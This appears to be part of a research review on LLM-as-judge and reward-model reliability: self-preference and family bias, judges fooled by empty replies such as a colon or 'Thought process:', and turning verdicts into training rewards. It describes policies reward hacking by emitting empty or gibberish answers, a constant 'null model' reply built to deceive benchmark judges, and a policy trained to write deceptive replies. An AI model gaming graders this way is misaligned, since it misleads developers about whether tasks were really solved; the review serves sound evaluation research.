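The judge effect accounts for how generous each judge is, and the selector effect accounts for how good each model's selections are. The self effect, the extra score a judge gives its own selections, was 0.18 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.06) without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which had given most selections one of two adjacent scores. A judge that scores almost everything highly will also overrate its own weak selections, which can look like self-preference.

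An analysis that kept all ten judges, including the two that were excluded, and let the self effect differ between judges also found no significant average effect. The effect varied widely between judges, though, so an average near zero doesn't mean that each judge is neutral.

In a second experiment, the judges rated pairs of selections that they had previously scored about equally. This time the prompt described each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false. The true source made no significant difference to the scores. The label moved them by 0.43 points on average, and all ten judges gave higher scores with the "own" label. Six judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised them, while GPT-5.5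 only lowered them.

The labels also affected ratings of written research proposals, though less strongly. The "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a 10-point scale and novelty scores by slightly more, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12.

### Judges that prefer other models' answers

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found the same variety between judges with ordinary text. They had 20 models answer 100 questions, and two stronger models scored the answers in steps of 0.25 on a 10-point scale. Answers no more than one step apart counted as equally good. Each of the 20 models then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure of bias is

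bias = share of pairs where the judge picks its own answer in both orders − the same share for a designated answer by another model

Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three were close to neutral. The average bias was less than 0.02. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both orders on 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, for a bias of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so on 19.3% of pairs, against a baseline of 42.2%, for a bias of −0.229.

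Yang and colleagues' baseline can't remove general preferences for style and length, although they intend it to. They count every pair of outside answers in both directions, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge is consistent. A judge that favours bulleted lists and also writes them would still get a positive score. The results are good evidence that judges disagree with the two scoring models about the judges' own answers, but weaker evidence that authorship is the reason.

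### Preference for the judge's model family

A judge can favour answers from other models in its own family. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open-weight models, each with a larger and a smaller version. Each family's judge compared answers from all four families in both orders, and no judge evaluated its own output. If the two orders produced contradictory verdicts, each answer received half a win.

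The obvious way to measure family preference is to ask whether a judge supports its own family more than the other three. But this mostly measures which family writes the best answers. Awuni and colleagues instead kept the answers fixed and asked whether they did better with a judge from their own family than with other judges:

| Family of the answers | Support from own family's judge | Average support from the other three judges | Family preference | Result of the obvious measure |
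|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | About 6 points |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | About 6 points |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |

The obvious measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi unbiased, but only because Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest. Under the better comparison, both have the same family preference. The overall preference is 6.7 points, larger than eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models in the top ten of the AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard snapshot the paper uses.

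Indecisive judges explained the high DBG scores of small models, but they can explain only part of this result. A judge that contradicted itself on every pair would give every family 50%. Indecision could therefore account for Yi, whose answers got 49.7% from its own judge and 42.1% from the others. It can't account for Qwen or Llama, whose answers were already above 50% with the other judges and rose further with their own. For Gemma, it could explain at most the rise from 45.9% to 50%. A real preference therefore remains for at least three of the four families.

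Differences in quality don't explain the family effect either. Awuni and colleagues had people label a sample of the pairs, and adding those labels to their statistical model barely changed the effect. But the labellers often disagreed, so the analysis could have missed small differences in quality.

### Familiar text, shared style or belief about authorship?

Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri proposed in 2024 that judges favour text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. Predictability is usually measured by *perplexity*, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. In Awuni and colleagues' data, answers from a judge's own family had an average log-probability of −0.69 per token (a perplexity of about 2), compared with −1.38 (about 4) for answers from other families. Adding this difference to their statistical model reduced the coefficient for family preference by 61%,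 from 0.299 to 0.116. Predictability is therefore closely tied to family preference, but it may not be the cause, because models in the same family also share formatting habits and training data.

Chen and colleagues found evidence that style plays a role. They had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both models' answers in the same style, which lowered the DBG score of the base model Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Rewriting also makes a judge's own text less predictable to it, so this result fits the familiarity explanation just as well. Awuni and colleagues found that a general measure of text similarity did not predict judges' preferences, though that measure largely ignores features such as lists and headings.

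The label experiment shows that stated authorship alone can change a score, because the selections were the same under both labels. Chae and colleagues argue that their first experiment also counts against familiarity, since a judge should find its own selections the most familiar. But Wataoka and colleagues' explanation is about predictable wording, which could not have produced a preference in that experiment because every model's wording came from the same stock sentences.

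In ordinary use, prompts seldom say who wrote an answer, so knowing the author can affect a judge's verdict only if the judge works out who it is, as Panickssery and colleagues suggested. They found that self-recognition correlates with self-preference, but this is weaker evidence now that the baseline has reversed GPT-4's apparent self-preference on the same kind of summaries. Familiarity is currently the most directly supported explanation for self-preference on unlabelled text.

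### Do scalar reward models have an equivalent?

A scalar reward model doesn't write answers, so it has none of its own to favour. The closest equivalent would be a preference for answers from the language model it was built from, or from related models. A fair test would be to train scalar models from several language models on the same preference data, have each score answers from all of those language models, and compare the scores as Awuni and colleagues did. A search found no such test.

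There is good evidence that scalar models inherit more general preferences. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, studied ten leading reward models built on Llama or Gemma. They asked questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the reward for each possible one-token answer. Models built on Llama ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", relatively higher, while those built on Gemma did the same for words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing ever.

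Before reward training, the language models already had the same leanings in the probabilities they gave to these words. To rule out differences in preference data, Christian and colleagues trained scalar models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B on the same data with the same settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the two narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed roughly constant. With another dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to remove most of the gap. Models built on Qwen still differed from both the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 pairs.

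A reward model therefore still reflects what its language model found likely, even after a linear layer replaces the text output layer. This resembles the familiarity effect in judges, as does the GENIES finding that reward models favour personas resembling internet text. But the experiment tested only single words, and a Llama-based reward model may favour the word "freedom" without scoring whole answers by Llama more highly.

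Sharing a base model does not guarantee that a reward model will suit the policy it trains. Malik and colleagues found that results dropped when the two were mismatched (see the first section), even though both came from the same base model. The reward models were built from Llama 3.1 Instruct, and the policy was Tulu 3 8B SFT, which differs from it only in later training. This is not evidence of self-preference, because the researchers measured the policy's performance on other tasks and did not compare the rewards for different models' answers.

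A fixed bonus for a related model's answers would also largely cancel out in such training, because the policy writes all the answers and the algorithm responds to differences between their rewards. The bonus would do more harm if a developer used the reward model to rank several models or to choose the best of several models' answers.

### Which repairs work?

The simplest fix is to leave out of the prompt any mention of who wrote each answer. This matters most when a model critiques and revises its own drafts, because the prompt may say that the draft is the model's own work. Hiding authorship doesn't stop a judge from favouring familiar wording. Paraphrasing the answers can reduce that bias, but it requires another model, which may change the answers' quality and will add its own style.

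Using a judge from a third model family avoids the direct conflict of interest, as when a Gemma judge compares a Qwen answer with a Llama answer. But family names are only a rough guide to how closely models are related, since a model may have trained on text written by a model from another family.

A panel with one judge from each family lets opposing preferences partly cancel. By the table above, the four judges' average would still favour Gemma over Llama, but only by roughly one point. An unbalanced panel can do considerably worse. Awuni and colleagues found that changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of pairwise outcomes compared with a balanced panel. Adding judges also helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes.

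Asking the judge to reason first does not reliably reduce self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues found that it reduced corrected self-preference in some cases but increased it for several Qwen models. Yang and colleagues also saw slight increases in some tests.

Their own method asks the judge to choose the better answer separately for relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer that wins on most of these wins overall. It lowered the measured bias by 31.5% on average in four judges that strongly favoured their own answers, without making them noticeably worse at recognising clearly better answers. Most of the improvement came from LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%, and the other three improved much less. The paper reports no results for judges such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 that undervalue their own answers. A method that lowered every judge's ratings of its own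 answers would make those judges less accurate.

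## How can an empty or meaningless answer be marked correct?

Some LLM judges mark an answer correct when it contains only a colon, even though their prompt includes the correct answer. Ordinary accuracy tests seldom reveal this fault because they contain only real attempts at an answer. But a policy trained on such a judge's scores can learn to exploit it and stop solving problems altogether. Extra training made one judge reject nearly all the empty answers researchers tried on it. A search found no comparable test of scalar reward models.

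### A training run that collapsed

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found the fault by accident while training a 7-billion-parameter policy on 30,000 questions. They used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches a known correct answer and 0 if it doesn't. A program can easily compare two numbers, but matching is harder when the same answer can be written in many ways, so the researchers used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to judge whether the answers matched.

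During training, the policy's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It then answered 94% of 5,000 new questions with only "Thought Process:" and most of the rest with a similar opening, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these replies correct.

### Ten answers without content

Zhao and colleagues tested twelve judges on ten fixed replies to find out how common the fault was. Four were a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon. Three were the English openings "Thought process:", "Solution" and "Let's solve this problem step by step." The other three were words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the ten contains an answer, so a judge's false positive rate on a reply is the share of questions for which it accepts that reply.

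Each judge saw the question, the correct answer and the reply. The prompt for general-purpose models told them to compare only the final answers, to reject anything unclear or incomplete, and to output only YES or NO. The questions came from two general datasets and three mathematics datasets: GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (high-school competition problems) and AIME (harder competition problems). The table gives the average over the ten replies for five of the judges:

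| Judge | Questions in many subjects | Highest average on any of the five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 66.2% | 89.1% (AIME) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 51.4% | 87.6% (GSM8K) |
| GPT-4o | 10.4% | 21.5% (GSM8K) |
| o1 | 0.9% | 17.6% (GSM8K) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.7% | 28.2% (AIME) |

o1 and Claude 4 Sonnet were rarely fooled on the questions in the first column, but both did much worse on mathematics. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted a blank space as correct on 57.7% of the MATH problems but on none of the multi-subject questions. A developer therefore has to test a judge on the kind of question it will grade in training.

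All five models are now old, but *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested two open-weight models from 2026 on 471 mathematics problems, using 14 kinds of meaningless or manipulative reply. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and almost none of the other replies. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted the phrase on only 3.2%, but accepted one particular punctuation mark on 84.7%. The fault therefore persists, though it can now be confined to a single string that a short test might miss. These results don't show how the largest commercial models of 2026 would do.

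### Why an accepted phrase can take over training

Qwen2.5-72B accepted "Thought process:" on 67% of the questions in many subjects. Suppose that a policy's honest attempts are right half the time, and that the judge makes no mistakes on those. An honest attempt then earns 0.50 on average, while the phrase earns 0.67. If the phrase makes up a share p of the policy's outputs,

average reward = 0.67p + 0.50(1 − p) = 0.50 + 0.17p

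Reinforcement learning makes an output more likely if its reward is above the average. The phrase is above it by 0.17(1 − p), and honest work is below it by 0.17p. At every stage, training therefore favours the phrase:

| Share of outputs that are the phrase | Average reward | Answers that are really correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 50% |
| 50% | 0.585 | 25% |
| 100% | 0.67 | 0% |

A developer who watched only the reward would see steady improvement. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes the general problem. If a judge accepts every correct answer, then

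average reward = P(correct) + P(wrong but accepted)

Training raises this sum, and nothing in the objective distinguishes the two parts.

The phrase would lose its advantage if the policy's honest accuracy rose above 67% before the phrase had spread. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) describes controlled runs in which a checker rewards any answer that contains a chosen word. In runs of this kind reported by Gupta and Joshi (2026) in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, the policy's accuracy ended at 0.6% with one such word, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors. But the policy did not exploit a word that earned the reward only half the time, presumably because trying to answer correctly earned more reward.

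### Which flaw does a policy find?

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the reply that triggers it. Lyu and colleagues therefore measure a flaw's *exposure*, the number of rewards it would earn per training step at the start:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers with the pattern × false positive rate

In one of their runs, the judge accepted an empty claim of expertise on 61% of problems and an empty promise of a proof on 90%. At the start, the policy wrote the claim in 2.1% of its answers and the promise in 0.6%. With 256 answers per step, the exposures were

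claim of expertise: 256 × 0.021 × 0.61 = 3.3

promise of a proof: 256 × 0.006 × 0.90 = 1.4

The policy exploited the claim of expertise first, although the promise fooled the judge more easily. In all 18 runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure, whereas the pattern with the highest false positive rate came first in only eight.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the policy had originally solved once or twice in eight attempts. In the simple model above, a phrase that the judge accepts 30% of the time would earn less than honest work on easy problems, but more on problems that the policy solves 17% of the time. GRPO adds to the effect by dividing rewards by their standard deviation within each group. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, each accepted answer gets an advantage (its reward relative to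 the group) of

advantage = √(7(1 − q) / 8q)

This is 1.9 at q = 0.2, a typical value for the hard problems, and 0.7 at q = 0.65, a typical value for the easy ones. An empty answer that happens to be marked correct therefore changes the policy almost three times as much on a hard problem as on an easy one.

Training against a vulnerable judge doesn't always fail. Lyu and colleagues had to add the 14 patterns to the policy's fine-tuning data because the original 1.5-billion-parameter policy produced any of them in only 19 of 174,760 answers. Without this addition, no exploitation occurred in 300 training steps. Chance also matters. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment on MATH in which five of ten otherwise identical runs collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

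### Why would a judge accept a colon?

Nobody has established the cause, but Zhao and colleagues have a plausible explanation. They noticed that Claude 4 Sonnet sometimes solved the question itself and then compared the reference answer with its own solution instead of with the reply it was supposed to check. Its solution matches the reference answer, so the judge outputs YES regardless of the reply.

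They suspect that larger models do this more, which would explain an odd pattern in the Qwen2.5 family. The 0.5-billion-parameter model had the lowest false positive rate but was useless as a judge, because it agreed with GPT-4o barely more often than chance. The false positive rate rose sharply at 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 to 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. Over all five datasets, it averaged 12.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model and 66.8% for the 72-billion-parameter model, so a larger judge is not reliably safer. Both Llama 3 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, averaged more than 75%.

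The researchers tried two changes to the prompt. One left out the question, so that the judge saw only the reply and the reference answer. The other asked the judge to reason first and took the majority of five verdicts:

| Dataset | 72B, standard prompt | 72B, no question | 72B, reasoning and voting | 7B, standard prompt | 7B, reasoning and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many subjects | 51.4% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 9.0% | 34.6% |
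| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 34.5% | 15.2% | 23.9% |
| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 95.5% | 12.8% | 87.6% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 81.0% | 22.1% | 51.6% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 38.1% | 3.9% | 4.2% |

On mathematics problems, leaving out the question almost eliminated the fault, as the explanation predicts, because a judge can't solve a problem it hasn't been shown. It helped much less on NaturalReasoning, which has open-ended questions, where the judge may also need the question to tell whether two long answers mean the same thing.

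The effect of reasoning partly fits the explanation. The 7-billion-parameter judge can solve most school arithmetic, and its error rate on GSM8K rose from 12.8% to 87.6% when it could work through the problem first. On AIME, where it can solve few problems, the rate hardly changed. But the 72-billion-parameter judge improved on three datasets, and Llama-3-8B improved on all five, so reasoning also helps some judges notice that the reply is empty. Zhao and colleagues changed reasoning and voting together, so we can't separate the effects of the two. Voting could not have corrected the errors on GSM8K, since most of the individual verdicts were probably wrong.

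*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) found Qwen2.5-72B much harder to fool, with only 1.2% of the paper's meaningless or manipulative replies accepted on average. The paper's prompt for general-purpose judges left out the question, which may account for most of the difference. It also explicitly told the judge to reject nonsense. However, when Lyu and colleagues gave Qwen3.6-35B-A3B the same prompt, that judge still accepted the punctuation mark on 84.7% of problems. It can't have done so because it was solving the problem, since it never saw the question, so judges probably have more than one reason to accept an empty reply.

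### Training a judge to reject empty openings

Zhao and colleagues' repair was to add examples of empty answers to the training data of an existing verifier, Multi-sub RM. Its developers had trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 160,000 examples, each with a question, a reference answer, a policy's answer and a YES or NO label. For each of 20,000 new examples, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini solve a question step by step, kept only the first sentence, and labelled it NO. Such a sentence typically introduces the calculation without giving a result. They then trained the same Qwen model to predict the label on all 180,000 examples and called the result Master-RM.

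The last column below is Cohen's kappa on 500 answers, which is 1 for perfect agreement with the human verdicts and 0 for agreement no better than chance:

| Judge | Average false positive rate | Highest rate for one reply on one dataset | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, prompted | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Multi-sub RM (160,000 examples) | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM (180,000 examples) | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

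Adding the truncated answers removed most of the remaining errors without noticeably reducing agreement. They helped mainly on NaturalReasoning, where the average error rate fell from 5.2% to 0.7%. Multi-sub RM's error rate was already close to zero on the other four datasets, so ordinary training as a verifier, perhaps helped by a different prompt, accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model.

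### How far does the repair extend?

The repair extends at least a little beyond its training examples. The added data contained none of the ten test replies, and its truncated sentences look nothing like punctuation. Yet acceptance of a blank space on NaturalReasoning fell from 11.5% to 0.1%, and acceptance of a colon fell from 11.0% to 2.9%. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether the repair also covers phrases from the end of a solution, such as a remark that the result has been checked. Their ten replies also don't include random characters, false claims that the answer is correct, or instructions addressed to the judge.

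Results from another verifier suggest that these cases need separate tests. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, to compare answers with references. This made it more accurate on real answers, but its resistance to meaningless ones changed unevenly:

| Kind of reply | Accepted before fine-tuning | Accepted afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Empty symbols | 23.6% | 29.5% |
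| Claims of authority | 21.7% | 35.0% |
| Random characters | 20.8% | 10.6% |

They then used each version of the judge as part of the reward for a policy with 7 billion parameters. With the fine-tuned judge, the reward rose suddenly after about 450 training steps, while GPT-4o judged the same answers to be getting worse. The policy had learned to output a single symbol or a long run of gibberish. Fine-tuning had halved the rate at which the judge accepted random characters, to 10.6%, but that was evidently still enough for the policy to exploit. This did not happen with the judge that had not been fine-tuned, despite its high false positive rates.

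Blocking known phrases one at a time is an even weaker defense. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern, and each time the policy exploited another. In two of those runs, the rule blocked the pattern that the policy had originally exploited first, and exploitation began only 10 and 20 steps later.

One family of trained verifiers, xVerify, has done well on a wider range of replies. Its smallest model accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems, and Huang and colleagues saw no sign of reward hacking in a policy they trained against a larger version. They attribute this partly to xVerify giving its verdict without reasoning, which leaves no intermediate text for a reply to influence. That can't be enough by itself, because Qwen2.5-72B also gave only a verdict when it accepted "Thought process:" on 67% of questions. xVerify's training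 probably matters more. Resistance to empty replies also doesn't show that a judge can spot a fluent wrong answer, which is harder.

### A constant reply that won on leaderboards

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) had earlier shown that judges without a reference answer could be fooled in a similar way. It tested a "null model", a program that gives the same irrelevant reply to every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where a judge compares each reply with another model's, the null model had a win rate of 86.5% after a correction for length. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench. Its reply was designed to deceive the judge, whereas "Thought process:" is an ordinary phrase that a policy can produce by chance. The result is now mainly of historical interest, but it shows that a high win rate on an automatic benchmark doesn't prove that a model answered the questions.

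### Do scalar reward models reward empty answers?

Two searches found no study that tested scalar reward models on these empty replies, so the most relevant comparison for choosing between the designs is missing. Huang and colleagues' finding that "discriminative" verifiers are more robust doesn't provide that comparison, because the term refers to xVerify, a language model that writes the label "Correct" or "Incorrect", not a scalar model.

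The closest evidence is limited. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives an example of a reward model that produces a meaningful score at every point in an answer. When the question was the capital of Italy, the model scored "Rome" highest. For "It is Rome", the score fell during the uninformative opening, then rose sharply at the correct word. This is the right behaviour, but the example covers only one easy question and a specially trained model. Gupta and Joshi also cite a false positive rate of only 2.0% for AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. However, the wrong answers in that test were corrupted solutions, not empty ones, and the model achieved that low rate while rejecting 39.2% of correct answers.

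Theory also doesn't settle whether a scalar model would score an empty answer highly. Preference datasets contain few empty answers, so the model's score for one depends on how it extrapolates from full-length text. A bias toward longer answers might lead it to give a lone colon a low score, but having learned to penalise errors might lead it to give a high one, since a colon contains no errors.

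Scalar scores have no natural boundary between correct and incorrect, but a researcher could easily test a scalar classifier by comparing its score for an empty reply with its scores for several honest attempts at the same question. GRPO training would reinforce the empty reply if it scored above the average of those attempts, even if every correct answer scored higher. For example, if two correct attempts score 3 and six wrong ones score −2, the average is −0.75, so training would reinforce a reply containing only a colon if it scored 0. A fair comparison with a generative judge would also require giving the reference answer to both scorers or to neither.

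## How is a written verdict turned into a training reward, and at what cost?

A developer can turn a judge's verdicts into rewards by using the probability the judge assigns to each verdict or by counting how many comparisons each answer wins. Counting worked better in the most direct test so far, but it requires many more judgments, and a single reasoned judgment can take over 100 times as much compute as a scalar score. NVIDIA nevertheless reported training models with generative reward models from late 2025.

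GRPO needs a reward for every sampled answer to compute that answer's advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A scalar reward model scores each answer directly. A pairwise judge only outputs which of two answers is better, so the developer needs a rule to convert its verdicts into one number per answer.

### From verdicts to numbers

One rule uses the probability of the verdict token as the reward. The policy writes a reference answer by choosing the most likely token at each step, and the judge compares each sampled answer with it. If the judge assigns a probability of 0.73 to the letter that labels the sampled answer, the reward is 0.73. In GRAM, Wang and colleagues average this probability over both answer orders to reduce position bias, which takes two judge calls per comparison.

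A pointwise judge already outputs a number, but a coarse one. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, use judges that grade answers from 0 to 9, and take the expected score as the reward:

expected score = sum over all scores x of x × P(x)

If the judge assigns 60% probability to a grade of 7 and 40% to an 8, the reward is the expected score, 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4. For another answer, it might assign 90% to a 7 and 10% to an 8, for a reward of 7.1. The most likely grade is 7 in both cases, so only the expected score separates the two answers.

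Pairwise judges can also compare the sampled answers with one another. In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues give an answer a reward of 0.1 for each other answer it beats, so four answers that win three, two, one and no comparisons get 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0. Liu and colleagues' pairwise judges and *SERL* (2025), a method in which one model both writes and judges the answers, use the share of comparisons won. The two rewards give the same advantages after GRPO's normalisation.

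The last rule compares every sampled answer with the same few *anchor* answers, which a frozen reference model writes before training. With eight anchors and the same factor of 0.1, an answer that beats six of them gets a reward of 0.6. Wang and colleagues keep the anchors fixed because anchors from the current policy would improve along with it, so the reward for an unchanged answer would keep falling.

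### Reasoning pushes the probabilities to the extremes

The verdict-token rule works badly with reasoning judges, because the verdict is nearly certain by the time the judge has written its analysis. Wang and colleagues tested a pointwise generative model that reasons before it labels an answer, and found that 42.3% of its label probabilities were below 0.1 and 46.0% were above 0.9.

Here is what this does to four answers of clearly different quality, with invented probabilities:

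| Answer | Probability of beating the reference | Advantage | Wins against the other three | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.99 | 1.01 | 3 | 1.34 |
| Good | 0.98 | 0.99 | 2 | 0.45 |
| Weak | 0.02 | −0.99 | 1 | −0.45 |
| Worst | 0.01 | −1.01 | 0 | −1.34 |

When the rewards are probabilities, the policy learns to prefer the top two answers to the bottom two, but gets almost no signal to prefer the best answer to the second best. Win counts give those two answers clearly different rewards.

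A different problem appears when the judge is confident that every answer beats the reference. Suppose it gives four answers probabilities of 0.99, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.97. GRPO divides each probability's difference from the mean by the small standard deviation, so the advantages are 0.90, −0.30, 0.90 and −1.51. The policy then gets full-sized updates from differences of one or two percentage points in the judge's confidence, which may be noise.

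GRAM omits the reasoning, which restores intermediate probabilities but loses any accuracy the reasoning added. The expected score can also lose its intermediate values, because a judge whose reasoning supports a 7 may put nearly all its probability on 7. The score would still separate answers that deserve different whole grades.

Win counts lose information too. If the verdicts are consistent, eight answers compared with one another always win 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 comparisons, whether they are nearly identical or range from excellent to useless. The gap between two win counts therefore doesn't reliably reflect the gap in quality, contrary to what Wang and colleagues argue. Anchors can reflect the size of a gap better, since two similar answers will usually beat about the same number of anchors. But once the policy's answers beat all the anchors, they all get the same reward and the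 policy stops learning from them.

### Do ranking-based rewards train better policies?

Wang and colleagues trained scalar and generative reward models on the same preference labels, then used them to train versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with groups of eight answers. At 3 billion parameters, the generative reward model ranked answers better than the scalar one, but using its probabilities as rewards produced a policy that was only slightly better. That policy won 31.4% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 30.5% with the scalar model. Using the same generative model's win counts as rewards raised the figure to 36.4%, and with eight anchors it was 35.8%.

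The results with 8-billion-parameter reward models follow the same pattern:

| Reward | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard v2 | MATH-500 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (policy before reinforcement learning) | 27.4% | 6.4% | 38.8% | |
| Scalar model | 33.2% | 7.4% | 42.0% | 8.2 hours |
| Verdict probability, with reasoning | 35.8% | 7.8% | 41.2% | 10.5 hours |
| Verdict probability, without reasoning | 35.1% | 8.0% | 43.6% | Not given |
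| Win count | 38.7% | 9.0% | 46.4% | 13.2 hours |
| Eight anchors | 39.4% | 11.0% | 47.8% | 10.6 hours |
| Win count, eight votes per comparison | 40.0% | 10.4% | 47.4% | 15.2 hours |
| Eight anchors, eight votes per comparison | 41.3% | 11.2% | 48.6% | 11.8 hours |

The paper's headline gains, from 35.8% to 41.3% on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 8.0% to 11.2% on Arena-Hard v2, are the differences between the last row and the better of the two probability-based rewards on each benchmark. Arena-Hard v2 has 500 prompts, so a 3.2-point gain is about 16 prompts. That gain alone would be weak evidence, but ranking-based rewards also led on AlpacaEval 2.0 with the smaller reward models and with a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

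More votes and more anchors both improved the policy, with diminishing returns. At 256 anchors, performance levelled off or fell slightly, perhaps because one model's answers become repetitive in such large numbers.

Part of the advantage could come from extra computation, since the last row uses 512 verdicts per prompt. To test this, Wang and colleagues gave the probability-based reward as many judge calls as the ranking-based ones, using the 3-billion-parameter models without extra votes:

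| Reward, equal number of judge calls | AlpacaEval 2.0 | MMLU-Redux | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict probability with majority voting | 32.8% | 52.8% | 45.2% |
| Verdict probability averaged over samples | 30.1% | 48.2% | 44.8% |
| Win count | 36.4% | 54.4% | 45.6% |
| Eight anchors | 35.8% | 55.0% | 46.4% |

Averaging over several analyses did worst, even though it should produce more intermediate values. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the ranking-based rewards led by three points or more. On MATH-500, they led majority voting by only 0.4 and 1.2 points, or two and six problems out of 500.

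That difference matters because LLM judges produce the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard scores. Wang and colleagues replaced AlpacaEval's default judge with GPT-4o and used GPT-5 for the final evaluation. They also used AlpacaEval's procedure to choose each run's best checkpoint. A policy could therefore score higher by writing what LLM judges like, and such judges can be badly wrong. Liu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter policy that wrote deceptive replies. When GPT-4.1, one of Arena-Hard v2's default judges, evaluated those replies, they won about 90% of the benchmark's creative-writing comparisons.

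MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux have known answers, so the gains there can't come from exploiting a judge's preferences, but they are small at equal computation. There is therefore good evidence that ranking-based rewards produce answers that other LLM judges prefer, but much weaker evidence that they produce better answers by a standard independent of judges. Using several judges helps somewhat, though judges can share a weakness. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* compared policies trained with two generative reward models, one of which had also learned from human critiques. Four recent judges, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, preferred the policy trained with the model that had learned from critiques by an average margin of 12.9 points, and that policy's answers were shorter.

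*RRC* also doesn't include a scalar model whose scores were converted into ranks. This control would take little compute, and it would show whether ranking itself improves training or only repairs the damage that reasoning does to probabilities.

### What if the preferences form a circle?

Unlike a scalar model, a pairwise judge can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Such cycles cause trouble even outside reinforcement learning, for example when a developer looks for the best of several answers by keeping a current winner and comparing it with each remaining answer in turn. This method takes one fewer comparison than there are answers, but a cycle can make the result depend on the order. Here, C wins if the developer compares A and B first, and A wins if the developer starts with B and C.

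Win counts give each answer in such a cycle one win, so the policy learns nothing about which is better. Wang and colleagues break the cycle with the Kemeny rule, which chooses the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose the judge votes eight times on each pair:

| Pair | Votes |
|---|---|
| A against B | 7 to 1 |
| B against C | 6 to 2 |
| C against A | 5 to 3 |

The ranking A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes. C, A, B contradicts 10, and B, C, A contradicts 12. The other three rankings contradict at least 12, so the rule chooses A, B, C, and the answers get credit for two, one and no wins. Eight answers have 40,320 possible rankings, so the method uses a shortcut. It settles the most lopsided pair first, then the next, and discards any verdict that would contradict those already accepted. Here it accepts A over B and B over C, which together imply A over C, so it discards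 the 5-to-3 vote for C over A.

Removing this step lowered AlpacaEval 2.0 scores by 0.6 points with the 3-billion-parameter reward model and 1.9 points with the larger one. Cycles therefore seem to do some harm, though they probably matter less than the choice between probabilities and rankings.

The repair assumes that cycles are mistakes. If the judge would prefer A to C with more careful reading, overruling it is right. But cycles can also reflect real preferences. Suppose that three readers rank the answers as follows:

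- Reader 1: A, B, C
- Reader 2: B, C, A
- Reader 3: C, A, B

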